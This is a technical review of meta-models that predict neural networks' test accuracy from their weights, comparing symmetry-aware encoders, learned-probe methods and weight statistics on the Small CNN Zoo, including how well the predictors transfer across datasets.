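Dayan and colleagues list accuracy as an example, but accuracy isn't always continuous. A failed SVHN classifier that predicts the same digit for every image might have two nearly equal output biases. A tiny change to either bias can switch the predicted digit, and accuracy then jumps from about 19% to the new digit's share of the images. The theorem applies more directly to the average loss, which changes smoothly.

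For properties of the weights that don't depend on neuron order, the encoders can fail. Dayan and colleagues construct two networks whose weight matrices have different ranks but which a graph neural network can't tell apart. A pair of the same kind is easy to build from two hidden layers of four neurons each. Let all biases be equal, let the first and last weight matrices contain only ones, and let the middle matrices be

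| Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

The ranks are 2 and 3, but in both networks every neuron has two ones among its connections to the other hidden layer, so every node in a layer receives identical messages in every round. The two networks compute the same function, as the result about functions requires, so failing to tell them apart can't affect a prediction of loss.

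The problem disappears if all the biases within each hidden layer are different. An encoder can then sort the neurons by bias, which puts every reordered copy of a network into the same order. In the example with neurons A and B, B always comes before A. An ordinary neural network can then take the sorted list as input. Such encoders can approximate any continuous property of the weights that doesn't depend on neuron order, including properties unrelated to the function the network computes. The set of networks must also be closed and bounded, so the biases within a layer can't come arbitrarily close to each other.

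Trained networks usually meet the condition, since an exact tie between two biases is unlikely. Networks stored at very low precision often break it, because their weights can take only a few values. Networks whose biases all begin at zero, as in the Small CNN Zoo, also break it at the start of training. Distinct biases are a convenient way to tell neurons apart, but Dayan and colleagues give alternative conditions that also work.

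Some meta-models return new weights instead of a prediction, for example to edit an image stored in a network. These meta-models are more limited, because the output network has the same architecture as the input network and may be too small to represent the new function. Dayan and colleagues had their meta-models return eight networks and average the results, which reduced the error on an image-editing task by 34% compared with the previous best method.

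None of this guarantees that training will find a good predictor, or establishes how many example networks training would need. The main theorems also don't cover convolutional networks like those in the Small CNN Zoo, or encoders with scaling symmetry.

### Adding scaling symmetry

The output of a permutation-equivariant layer still depends on the arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron. Rescaling neuron A by a factor of 10 doesn't change the network's function, but it raises the example layer's output for A's first weight from 13 to 85.9. Although B hasn't changed, the output for its first weight also rises, from 11 to 24.5, because A's larger weights raise the column mean and the overall mean.

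Other activation functions have related symmetries. For tanh and sine, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) handles both cases with a graph meta-model called ScaleGMN.

Suppose each hidden neuron i has been rescaled by a factor aᵢ. The weight w from neuron j to neuron i then becomes (aᵢ/aⱼ) · w. If the description of neuron j grows by aⱼ, the product of weight and description grows by

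(aᵢ/aⱼ) · aⱼ = aᵢ

This is the receiving neuron's factor, which the method needs because messages have to scale with the neuron that receives them, as *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) explains. Multiplying along edges therefore keeps all the factors consistent from layer to layer.

Products alone would be too simple to learn much, so ScaleGMN also multiplies descriptions by learned quantities that don't depend on scale. These can be computed from a vector's direction. For the neuron (2, −1, 3) from the introduction, the incoming weight and bias form the vector (2, −1), and those of its rescaled copy form (20, −10). Dividing either vector by its length gives (0.894, −0.447). A neural network can turn this direction into multipliers for the original vector, and the result is still 10 times larger for the rescaled copy. Removing the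 remaining scale factors before pooling makes the final prediction independent of scale.

*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues, 2024) extends the tensor layers instead. Its method, Monomial-NFN, uses linear layers that respect both reordering and rescaling, which rules out almost every term in the original rule. Between two hidden layers, the new number at the position of weight w has to scale by aᵢ/aⱼ, as w does. The other weights in its row and column, the biases and the weights of adjacent layers all scale by different factors, so the only term left is w itself.

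In the first layer, a new number can combine all of one neuron's incoming weights and its bias, because the network's inputs have no scaling factors. In the last layer, it can combine one neuron's outgoing weights. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions limit what the predictor's layers can express. The predictor's layers can't use the sorting trick or compare incoming with outgoing weights.

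Monomial-NFN loses information about weight sizes in a small network with one output. Before pooling, it applies functions that ignore the positive scale of each entry, so it keeps only the sign of a single outgoing weight. It therefore treats a neuron (2, −1, 3) the same as (2, −1, 30), although the second contributes ten times as much to the output. ScaleGMN can distinguish them because it multiplies along the edge, which gives (6, −3) for the first and (60, −30) for the second. Monomial-NFN loses less in a convolutional layer, where it can keep the relative sizes of the numbers within each filter grid.

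### The rescaling test

Tran and colleagues designed the rescaling test that lowered StatNN's τ, drawing the scaling factors uniformly between 1 and an upper limit. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* repeats it with more methods. These are the values of τ on the ReLU networks of the Small CNN Zoo:

| Meta-model | No rescaling | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
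| StatNN | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.523 | 0.516 |
| NFN, all layers reorderable | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| NFN, hidden layers only | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.891 | 0.601 |
| Neural graph | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.858 | 0.851 |
| Monomial-NFN | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Monomial-NFN, quasi-equivariant | 0.926 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.923 | 0.924 |

Every method without scaling symmetry gets worse, but by very different amounts. The all-layer NFN loses only 0.036, while the hidden-only NFN loses 0.325, nearly all of it in the last step. Both have the same information about scale, so the hidden-only NFN's larger loss probably reflects difficulty fitting such large numbers as well as the missing symmetry.

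The rescaling test is also more extreme than its upper limits suggest, because the factors are drawn uniformly. A draw between 1 and 10,000 exceeds 1,000 nine times out of ten, so most neurons grow more than a thousandfold. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like that. Without rescaling, Monomial-NFN does no better than the hidden-only NFN, so building in scaling symmetry brings no measurable benefit on the ReLU networks as training left them. Monomial-NFN also loses information about outgoing weights, but this doesn't seem to do much harm, which suggests that ranking these networks requires little of that information.

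On the tanh networks, where the symmetry is a change of sign, Monomial-NFN does slightly better even on unaltered data. Tran and colleagues report 0.939, compared with 0.933 for the hidden-only NFN and 0.913 for StatNN. Monomial-NFN also uses at most half as many parameters as the hidden-only NFN.

The quasi-equivariant version in the last row relaxes the symmetry. Write θ for the weights, g for a reordering or rescaling that preserves the function, and F for a meta-model layer. Strict equivariance requires F(g · θ) = g · F(θ). Quasi-equivariance requires only

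F(g · θ) = g′ · F(θ)

where g′ is some function-preserving change that may depend on both g and θ. The layer's outputs for two copies of one function may then differ by more than the original change, as long as they still represent the same function. To build such a layer, the method takes a strictly equivariant one and multiplies its output by learned scaling factors close to 1, which it computes from weight statistics.

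Using the factors raised τ from 0.922 to 0.926 on the unaltered networks, with 3.9% more parameters. Making Monomial-NFN 69% larger raised it only to 0.923. It is unclear why the factors help, because the final step of an accuracy predictor is strictly invariant and should cancel any true rescaling before it. The gain may come from how the implementation applies the factors, for instance if they differ between the several numbers attached to each weight. It may also be partly noise, since the reported errors are 0.001 to 0.002.

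### How large is the gain over statistics?

The usual benchmark is the CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo, with both ReLU and tanh networks. The most recent score in the table below belongs to the Universal Weight Encoder, the meta-model that *Interfaces and Modules* presented in October 2026. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs in the wrong order, ignoring ties:

| Meta-model | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
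|---|---|---|
| StatNN, as scored by Zhou and colleagues | 0.915 | 4.25% |
| NFN, all layers reorderable | 0.922 | 3.90% |
| NFN, hidden layers only | 0.934 | 3.30% |
| Neural graph, graph neural network | 0.931 | 3.45% |
| Neural graph, transformer | 0.935 | 3.25% |
| ScaleGMN | 0.941 | 2.95% |
| Universal Weight Encoder | 0.933 | 3.35% |

The best-scoring predictor in the table makes about 30% fewer errors than StatNN when ranking pairs of networks. That is only 13 fewer errors per 1,000 pairs, so it would rarely make a difference to someone choosing between two networks.

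Even this gap probably overstates what the raw weights add. StatNN feeds its statistics to a neural network, but in 2020 Unterthiner and colleagues reached a τ of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 by feeding statistics to boosted trees. The splits and fitting procedures may differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But a better predictor using the same 56 statistics seems to close most of the gap, so any comparison meant to show that a new encoder beats statistics should include boosted trees as a baseline.

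The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because StatNN ignores neuron order too. The table mainly shows the value of using individual weights and their connections. Testing symmetry requires a baseline that takes the same weights as input but doesn't have the symmetry built in. Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on networks that each store an image of a handwritten digit. An ordinary neural network recognised the digit from the raw weights 14.5% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Adding copies with reordered neurons to its training data raised this to 21.0%, while both versions of NFN scored above 92%. Tran and colleagues later got lower scores for NFN on such networks, between 66% and 70%, but the ordinary network was still near 11%. The image is stored in the way the weights connect, so a predictor does poorly if it relies on summary statistics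 or on each weight's position in the list.

Predicting accuracy in the Small CNN Zoo evidently requires much less of this. Its CIFAR-10 part leaves permutation-equivariant encoders little room for improvement. Repeated runs of one method differ by about 0.001 to 0.002. Some differences in the table are larger than that, but no larger than the effect of changing the setup. The neural graph is 0.016 ahead of StatNN on the full CIFAR-10 set and 0.018 behind it on the ReLU networks alone. Kofinas and colleagues themselves call the gap on this benchmark narrow. Differences of a few thousandths between methods that can express the same functions probably reflect size, tuning and ease of training.

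The methods differ more on SVHN, where StatNN reaches a τ of 0.843, the all-layer NFN 0.856 and the hidden-only NFN 0.931. The hidden-only NFN orders 3.5% of pairs wrongly, compared with 7.9% for StatNN. So noise in the ranking doesn't fully explain the low τ of weight statistics on SVHN, although the cluster of networks near 19% might have suggested that it did.

The failed networks could explain much of this gain. A network that predicts the same digit for every image has an accuracy equal to that digit's share of the test set, so ranking such networks requires knowing which digit each one predicts. The hidden-only NFN retains which output bias belongs to which digit, while StatNN does not. Scoring only networks that beat the best constant answer would show how much of the gain remains for working networks, but Zhou and colleagues report only the overall score.

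## Can a network be judged by its responses to learned inputs?

In theory, an equivariant encoder can imitate a network's computation on any chosen input. Probing skips the imitation and simply runs the network. The meta-model feeds the same artificial inputs, or probes, to every network and predicts accuracy from the outputs. For a network f and k probes, the prediction is

ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(p_k))

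where C is an ordinary neural network. Training adjusts C and the probes together. If the networks classify images, each probe is an image, and each of its pixels is a number that training can change just as it changes a weight. Fitting still requires networks with known accuracies, but judging a new network requires no real images.

*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compares this with analyzing unknown software, where running a program on chosen inputs is more common than studying its code.

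### Why neuron order and scale drop out

The two-neuron network from the introduction outputs 11 and 3 for probes at x = 2 and x = 0. Every copy with reordered or rescaled neurons gives the same outputs, because these changes don't alter the function. C therefore makes the same prediction for all of them.

Probing needs no special layers for this. It even respects symmetries that nobody built in, such as changes to the outgoing weight of a neuron that is never active, because C receives only the network's outputs.

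The drawback is that the responses describe the function only at the probes. The networks ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 3) agree for every x up to 3, so both return 1 for a probe at x = 2. For a probe at x = 3.5, they return 2.5 and 3. If the two networks differ in accuracy, training can move this second probe to the right, where the responses differ more (4 and 6 at x = 5). But a probe that starts at x = 2 may never move, because a small step in either direction leaves the two responses equal.

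### Freely learned inputs overfit

Kahana and colleagues first tried plain probing, which learns every pixel of every probe directly. It ranked the CIFAR-10 networks of the Small CNN Zoo about as well as a graph meta-model. Then they replaced the learned probes with synthetic images of randomly overlapping shapes and trained only C. This worked about as well, so learning the probes had barely helped.

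Learned inputs did worse than random ones on another task. Each network in that test stores a picture of a garment by mapping a position to the brightness there, and the meta-model classifies the garment. It was right 80.8% of the time with 128 learned positions and 85.6% of the time with 128 random positions.

The likely cause is overfitting. A set of 128 grayscale probes of 32 × 32 pixels each has 131,072 adjustable numbers, and training can tune them to quirks of the networks in the fitting set. The learned images looked like low-level noise, similar to the patterns used to fool image classifiers.

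The proposed remedy, ProbeGen, produces all the probes with one shared generator G:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

Each zᵢ is a learned list of 32 numbers. For images, G is a stack of convolutional layers that doubles the image's height and width at every step. This makes neighbouring pixels correlated and gives the probes structure at several scales, as photographs have, although the method uses no photographs.

Unusually, G has no nonlinear functions between its layers, so it can only compute what a single linear layer could, because B · (A · z) = (B · A) · z. However many weights G has, every probe is a weighted sum of the same 32 patterns, plus a fixed image if the layers have biases. Freely learned probes don't have this limit. G still trains differently from a single layer, because gradient descent on several multiplied matrices tends to favour simpler solutions.

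The ablations support this explanation. Putting nonlinear functions back into the generator increased overfitting and lowered the scores, and removing the generator caused even more overfitting. A linear generator with fully connected layers also did worse than the convolutional one, so the image-like structure helps too.

### Scores and computing cost

Kahana and colleagues describe the task as predicting generalization error, but the target is test accuracy and not the gap between training and test accuracy. These are their results on the CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo:

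| Meta-model | Probes | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | none | 0.914 | 4.30% |
| Neural graph, transformer | none | 0.935 | 3.25% |
| Neural graph, transformer | 128 | 0.938 | 3.10% |
| Plain probing | 128 | 0.936 | 3.20% |
| ProbeGen | 64 | 0.956 | 2.20% |
| ProbeGen | 128 | 0.957 | 2.15% |

ProbeGen makes half as many ranking errors as StatNN and a third fewer than plain probing. It also beats ScaleGMN, whose score of 0.941 was the best among the symmetric encoders. Repeated runs differ by about 0.001, so its lead over ScaleGMN is much clearer than the differences between those encoders.

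The StatNN row complicates an earlier comparison, because Kahana and colleagues fed the statistics to boosted trees but scored no higher than Zhou and colleagues did with a neural network. The τ of 0.93 that Unterthiner and colleagues reached with boosted trees may therefore be partly due to their search over 1,000 configurations, or to a different split. ProbeGen also scores well above that.

Probing also takes little compute. For a batch of 64 networks from the zoo with 128 probes each, ProbeGen uses 3.41 billion arithmetic operations and the neural-graph transformer uses 94.56 billion, about 28 times as many. On small networks that store handwritten digits, the difference is more than a thousandfold. A graph meta-model has to process every neuron and connection with networks of its own, while probing only runs the input network 128 times.

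Learning the probes is more demanding because the gradients have to pass through several whole networks per batch. Kahana and colleagues liken the resources needed to those for training such a network, and consider models the size of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, out of reach without further work. Probing also requires outputs with a fixed meaning. If one network's third output stands for "cat" and another's for "truck", C can't compare their responses.

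Measuring accuracy on 128 labelled test images would give a standard error of about 4 points for a network with 40% accuracy, so learned probes may well do better than that. But real images could also serve as probes, with a trained C applied to the network's responses. Kahana and colleagues assume that no such images are available and don't test this, so it is unclear how much prediction accuracy is lost by using artificial inputs.

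### Much of the signal is confidence

The responses themselves suggest what C might be using. On CIFAR10 Wild Park, a collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers with mixed architectures, accurate networks tended to give one class most of the probability for each probe, while poor ones spread it more evenly. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ qᵢ · ln qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability of class i. Ten equal probabilities give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. A probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 0.50.

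Kahana and colleagues trained a classifier on only the entropy for each probe. Its τ was 0.877, compared with 0.932 for the full ProbeGen with 128 probes. On the same collection, StatNN scored 0.719 and the neural-graph transformer without probes scored 0.817. A classifier that uses only how confident a network is about meaningless images thus ranks these networks better than a graph meta-model with access to every weight. ProbeGen also needs few probes, since it reached 0.926 with 16.

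Confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, though. Doubling the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer changes none of its predictions, but it lowers the entropy of its output probabilities. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, for example, the probability of the first class rises from 88% to 98%. Accounting for neuron symmetry doesn't solve this, because the doubled network computes a different function with the same accuracy. Training methods that raise or lower a network's confidence could mislead the meta-model in the same way, and Kahana and colleagues don't test for this.

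### Probing a single weight matrix

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) adapted probing to large networks by applying it to one layer. Its method, ProbeX, multiplies the layer's weight matrix by learned vectors and makes its prediction from the results, without running the rest of the network.

This loses the symmetry that made probing attractive. In the earlier example with neurons A and B, the incoming weights were (1, 3) and (5, 1). The probe u = (1, 0) picks out the first weight of each neuron, so the response is (1, 5). Listing B first changes the response to (5, 1), and rescaling A by 10 instead changes it to (10, 5). Each entry in the response is a weighted sum of a neuron's weights. Horwitz and colleagues prove that with enough probes and no nonlinear steps, their method can compute exactly what a linear model on the layer's raw weights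 can.

ProbeX works because its networks are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, which keeps their neurons in roughly the same roles and order. Horwitz and colleagues tested how much this matters on two populations of 500 small ResNets, with each network trained on 25 of 50 possible classes. A linear meta-model predicted which classes a network was trained on. Its accuracy was 84.4% when all the networks started from the same weights, and 50.2%, no better than guessing, when each started from its own random weights. The shared weights came from a single epoch of training on other classes.

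Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) prove in *What Linear Probes Miss* that a few learned vectors can also miss differences between matrices. For example, neurons with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give the response 2 to the single probe u = (1, 1). Heo and colleagues therefore add responses of the form XᵀX · u, where X is the weight matrix. These depend on products of weights, and are (4, 0) for the first neuron and (0, 4) for the second.

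Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, subtract the pre-trained matrix W₀ and probe the displacement W − W₀. On fine-tuned ResNets, this raised the accuracy of identifying training classes from 91.1% to 96.8%. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size barely changed the accuracy. They also replace W₀ with a learned reference, which can start from the average of the fine-tuned networks when W₀ is unavailable.

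The three studies offer little evidence about accuracy or training settings, because their main experiments predict what a network was trained on. The clearest exception concerns which pre-trained network a model was fine-tuned from. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 vision transformers fine-tuned from three pre-trained networks and clustered them by the weights of a single layer, without labels or probes. The clusters matched the three origins perfectly, which is consistent with the large distances between pre-trained networks that Falk and colleagues measured.

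Displacement looks like a promising input for predicting the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, it is

W − W₀ = −η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where g₁ to g_T are the gradients at each update. However, Shin and colleagues standardise every set of responses by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Responses of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do responses of 2 and 6 from a displacement twice as large. With W₀ as the reference, the direct responses therefore lose the distance moved, which is the most obvious trace of the learning rate. The responses built from products of weights may keep some of it. A meta-model for training settings would do better to keep the distance as a separate input.

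The data for such a test already exist. Horwitz and colleagues' collection includes 4,000 image classifiers fine-tuned with randomly drawn learning rates, weight decay and numbers of epochs, along with their test accuracies. They leave predicting anything other than training classes to future work.

### Does running a network count as reading its weights?

One could object that whole-network probing belongs to a different subject because it measures behaviour. Once the probes are fixed, they can be used to judge a network through an online interface, without access to its weights. Unterthiner and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately avoided running networks.

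Probing still fits the formal definition of the task. The probes are constants, so the prediction depends only on W, and running the network is one way to process W. The line between the two approaches isn't sharp, since symmetric encoders can in theory learn to do the same thing. In practice they don't seem to learn it fully. Adding 64 probes to the neural-graph transformer raised its τ on CIFAR10 Wild Park from 0.817 to 0.888, which would be surprising if the transformer had already been simulating the network on useful inputs.

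The objection does limit what the scores mean. The weights already determine a network's accuracy. Probing shows that the outputs for a few dozen artificial inputs are enough to rank the networks in this zoo very well. The ranking does not require neuron order, the scale of hidden neurons or the other arbitrary features of the weight list.

This is the best evidence so far that accuracy can be predicted from what a network computes, without using incidental traces in its weights. It doesn't show that StatNN or the graph meta-models use the same information. It also doesn't fully rule out the training recipe as a shortcut for predicting accuracy, since settings such as weight decay affect how confident a network is.

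No set of probes can distinguish two networks that compute the same function, even if one was trained with Adam and the other with SGD. A weight statistic could still reveal the optimizer, possibly from the biases in front of batch normalization, which Adam may move and SGD leaves in place.

Other settings do change the function. The two-neuron ReLU network responds to inputs of 10, 20 and 30 with 58, 118 and 178, which lie on a straight line. A tanh network's outputs would level off, so large inputs could reveal the activation function. Kahana and colleagues predict only accuracy and the content of stored images, so they don't show how well this works. One could test it directly on Eilertsen and colleagues' 16,000 networks by training one classifier on probe responses and another on raw weights to identify each network's optimizer and initialization method. If the classifier trained on weights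 did much better, the difference would suggest how much of the information about these settings lies in parts of the weights that don't affect the function.

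## Do predictors work on networks trained on other datasets?

Nearly all the scores so far come from tests in which the meta-model had already seen networks trained on the same dataset. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar network may have no model zoo for its dataset, so it matters whether a predictor still works on a new one. Unterthiner and colleagues tested this by fitting boosted trees to the per-layer weight statistics of one part of the Small CNN Zoo and applying them, without any adjustment, to the other three parts. These are the values of Kendall's τ between predicted and true test accuracy:

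| Fitted on | Tested on MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

When predictors are tested on networks trained on the same dataset as the ones they learned from, Kendall's τ is between 0.85 and 0.93. On networks trained on a different dataset, it falls to between 0.60 (SVHN to MNIST) and 0.80 (MNIST to CIFAR-10), with an average of 0.71. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.71 means that the predictor orders about 85% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with about 95% on the same dataset.

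Similar subject matter doesn't seem to help predictors transfer. MNIST and SVHN both show the digits 0 to 9, yet transfer from SVHN to MNIST is the worst in the table, and the MNIST predictor does worse on SVHN than on clothes or photographs. Unterthiner and colleagues only scaled the pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, so the images still differ a lot in brightness and contrast. They expected this to affect the filters and were surprised that the predictors still ranked the networks so well.

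Predictors fitted on SVHN networks transfer worst, with an average τ of 0.66 on the other three datasets. This may be because SVHN's classes differ in size, which can give even failed networks uneven output biases. On the other datasets, uneven biases suggest that a network has learned something.

### Accuracy depends on the data as well as the weights

In the formal version of the task, the weights W determine a network's accuracy only because the data source is fixed. The same weights can have very different accuracies, Acc_P(W) and Acc_Q(W), on two sources P and Q.

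Suppose a ten-class network is right on 90% of the images from P. Let Q contain the same images with each label shifted to the next class in a cycle, so that cats are labelled "dog", dogs are labelled "frog", and so on. The network's correct answers under P are all wrong under Q, so its accuracy under Q is at most 10%. A predictor F that receives only W returns the same number in both cases. Since the two accuracies differ by at least 80 percentage points, F must be off by at least 40 points in one of them.

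Rankings have the same problem. A network trained on digits will normally recognise digits better, and clothes worse, than one trained on clothes. A predictor given only the weights must rank the two networks the same way for both datasets, so its ranking is wrong for one of them.

Asefaw and colleagues used their method to pick the closest match for each of six new datasets from ResNet-18s trained on other datasets. Before any further training, the chosen networks averaged 26% accuracy on the new datasets, barely above the 23.5% or so that untrained networks would get by guessing. Their accuracy was low partly because their outputs stood for different classes.

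A predictor can still transfer because Unterthiner and colleagues measure each network's true accuracy on the dataset it was trained on. Training a network on the relabelled data Q could produce W with its outputs reordered, but not W itself. The reordered network would have 90% accuracy on Q. Both networks have the same per-layer statistics, so a prediction of 90% would be right for both.

A predictor that transfers to networks trained on other datasets is therefore estimating how well a network with similar weights usually does on its own training task. Without access to the data, it can do this only through regularities in how training shapes weights, and it cannot determine whether a network suits some other task.

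### Why the order survives while the levels drift

Suppose that the weight statistics reveal some quality q, such as how successfully a network has trained, and that accuracy on dataset D is g_D(q), where g_D is an increasing function. A predictor fitted on MNIST learns g_MNIST(q). When it is applied to a CIFAR-10 network, its error is

g_MNIST(q) − g_CIFAR(q)

This difference can be large because the same q means a higher accuracy on an easy dataset than on a hard one. But accuracy increases with q on both datasets, so the predictor still ranks the networks correctly even when its predicted accuracies are badly wrong, as in the four-network example in the introduction.

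In the zoo, most MNIST networks have an accuracy above 60%, while the best CIFAR-10 network reaches only 56%. In the scatter plots of Unterthiner and colleagues, predictions for a new dataset deviate from the true values, which they attribute to the difference in average accuracy. They report τ rather than R² for these tests. The CIFAR-10 accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 11.5 points, so predictions that were 12 points too high on average would give a negative R².

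The simple model overestimates how well predictors rank networks, since it implies a τ of 1. Some patterns in the weights must correlate with high accuracy on one dataset but not on another.

Measuring the accuracy of a few networks on the new dataset would be enough to correct the levels roughly, but this takes labelled data.

### What the four parts of the zoo have in common

The four parts of the Small CNN Zoo differ mainly in their images. They share one architecture, the same hyperparameter ranges and the same training length, and each has many failed runs.

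Failed runs can explain some of the transfer, but not all of it. Suppose a predictor sorts networks perfectly into k equally large groups by accuracy, and guesses the order within each group. About 1/k of all pairs fall within a group and contribute nothing on average, so

τ = 1 − 1/k

A predictor that perfectly sorted networks into two equal groups, failed and working, but couldn't rank them within each group would get a τ of 0.5 (ignoring ties). Unequal groups would lower the score. With three equal groups τ would be 0.67, and with four it would be 0.75. The average transfer score of 0.71 is therefore about what a perfect sort into three or four groups would give. Such a sort is coarse, but it does more than separate failed networks from working ones.

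The shared hyperparameter ranges are harder to rule out as an explanation for transfer. Hyperparameters alone explain over 90% of the variance in accuracy within each dataset. If the settings that fail on MNIST also tend to fail on CIFAR-10, a predictor could transfer by recognising traces of those settings in the weights, such as the bias patterns that distinguish SGD. One could test this by fitting trees to the hyperparameters on one dataset and evaluating them on the others. The zoo has the data for this, but Unterthiner and colleagues ran their transfer tests only with weight statistics. If these trees transferred just as well, there would be little reason to think the weights reveal anything universal about good networks.

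Their experiment with fully connected networks shows that the transfer isn't peculiar to one convolutional architecture. They used the same hyperparameter ranges and statistics, but with a random forest as the predictor. These are the values of τ when the networks used for fitting and testing have the same width:

| Neurons per hidden layer | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | SVHN to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.582 | 0.489 |
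| 16 | 0.608 | 0.558 |
| 32 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| 64 | 0.633 | 0.654 |

The average is 0.60, compared with about 0.75 for the convolutional networks on the same two datasets. The architecture may not be the reason for the lower scores, because the forests were trained on far fewer networks, roughly 2,000 per width and dataset instead of 15,000.

### Set-based encoding

A more elaborate meta-model might find regularities that hold better across datasets. *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an encoder called SNE. Like SANE, SNE cuts each layer's weights into chunks of a fixed length. An attention-based network turns each chunk into a vector, then combines the chunk vectors into one vector per layer and the layer vectors into one for the whole network. SNE also adds codes for each layer's type and depth. Because it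 can take any number of chunks and layers, one encoder works for different architectures.

"Weight tying" in the title refers to the shared coefficients that build permutation symmetry into equivariant layers. SNE doesn't have these. Instead, its training loss includes a penalty for giving different outputs f for a network x and a reordered copy g · x:

½ · ‖f(x) − f(g · x)‖²

If the predictor outputs 0.62 for a network and 0.58 for the copy, the penalty is ½ · 0.04² = 0.0008. The penalty encourages the symmetry but doesn't guarantee it. Andreis and colleagues found that it made a big difference only for fully connected networks.

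They fitted SNE and several other meta-models to each part of the Small CNN Zoo and tested them on all four. Their headline averages, 0.761 for SNE and 0.734 for StatNN, include the tests on the same dataset. The table below separates the two kinds of test and adds the boosted trees from 2020:

| Meta-model | Same dataset, average τ | Other datasets, average τ | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
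| Ordinary neural network on raw weights | 0.860 | 0.535 | 0.486 |
| StatNN | 0.899 | 0.679 | 0.502 |
| NFN, all layers reorderable | 0.910 | 0.692 | 0.567 |
| NFN, hidden layers only | 0.918 | 0.634 | 0.494 |
| SNE | 0.914 | 0.710 | 0.643 |
| Boosted trees on weight statistics | 0.905 | 0.708 | 0.60 |

SNE beats StatNN in 10 of the 12 transfers, but on average it only matches the boosted trees. Over 40% of its average lead over StatNN comes from a single transfer from Fashion MNIST, where StatNN scores 0.502 and SNE 0.664. The trees never score below 0.65 when fitted on Fashion MNIST, so StatNN's low score seems to come from its neural network rather than from the statistics. SNE's worst transfer is somewhat better than the trees' worst. The two studies may have used different splits, but the comparison gives little reason to think that reading every weight improves transfer.

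The hidden-only NFN is the best method on familiar datasets and the second worst on new ones. It keeps track of which output is which, and it likely ranks lower on new datasets because it learns facts about particular classes. Facts about the "cat" output on CIFAR-10 don't help with an output that stands for a kind of clothing.

The digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, offer a rough check because their outputs stand for the same ten digits. In the two transfers between them, the hidden-only NFN is on average 0.01 behind the version that treats all layers as reorderable, compared with 0.07 in the other ten transfers. This is consistent with the explanation, but two transfers are too few to confirm it.

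Zhou and colleagues reported a τ of 0.931 for the hidden-only NFN on SVHN, far ahead of StatNN, but an advantage this large may not be reproducible. Andreis and colleagues got 0.862 for the same method and dataset, although the two studies agree to within 0.003 on the other NFN and StatNN scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Andreis and colleagues suggest a different reason why SNE transfers. They trained the encoders on all four parts of the zoo together and plotted the resulting codes. NFN's codes formed clearly separate regions for the four datasets, while SNE's were mixed almost evenly. Separating the datasets helps a predictor estimate accuracy levels on familiar datasets, because it can learn a typical accuracy for each, but it has no learned typical accuracy to use on an unfamiliar one. The plots are only suggestive, though, because each encoder in the transfer tests was trained on a single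 dataset.

A good part of SNE's transfer across datasets seems to depend on the shared architecture. Andreis and colleagues trained new zoos on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN using an architecture with three convolutional and two dense layers, fitted SNE to these, and tested it on the Small CNN Zoo. For the six transfers between different datasets, the average τ was 0.57, compared with 0.72 when the architecture stayed the same. When the architecture changed but the dataset stayed the same, the average was only 0.59. The new zoos may also differ from the Small CNN Zoo in other ways, which could explain some of the drop.

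### Held-out datasets in recent work

No accuracy predictor from 2025 or 2026 that uses only weights seems to have had a comparable test. *Interfaces and Modules* holds out whole architectures from its transformer zoo, but all 1,200 networks were trained on CIFAR-100. Asefaw and colleagues held out six datasets, but used them to test how well their method finds and generates networks, not how well it predicts accuracy.

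*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements recorded early in training instead of weights, but its design would suit weight-based predictors well. It covers six combinations of architecture and dataset (CIFAR-10 or Fashion MNIST). For every ordered pair of combinations, it fits boosted trees to 80% of the runs from one and tests them, without refitting, on a held-out 20% from the other. It scores pairs that differ only in dataset separately from pairs that also differ in architecture.

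Median final accuracy in the study ranges from 40.9% to 89.2% across the six combinations, so a fixed threshold for a "good" run would mostly separate easy combinations from hard ones. The study instead compares each run with the median of its own combination, and reports rank correlation alongside the raw error. For a version of the study that predicts from weights alone, the most useful additions would be a baseline that gets only the hyperparameters and a separate score for networks that learned something.

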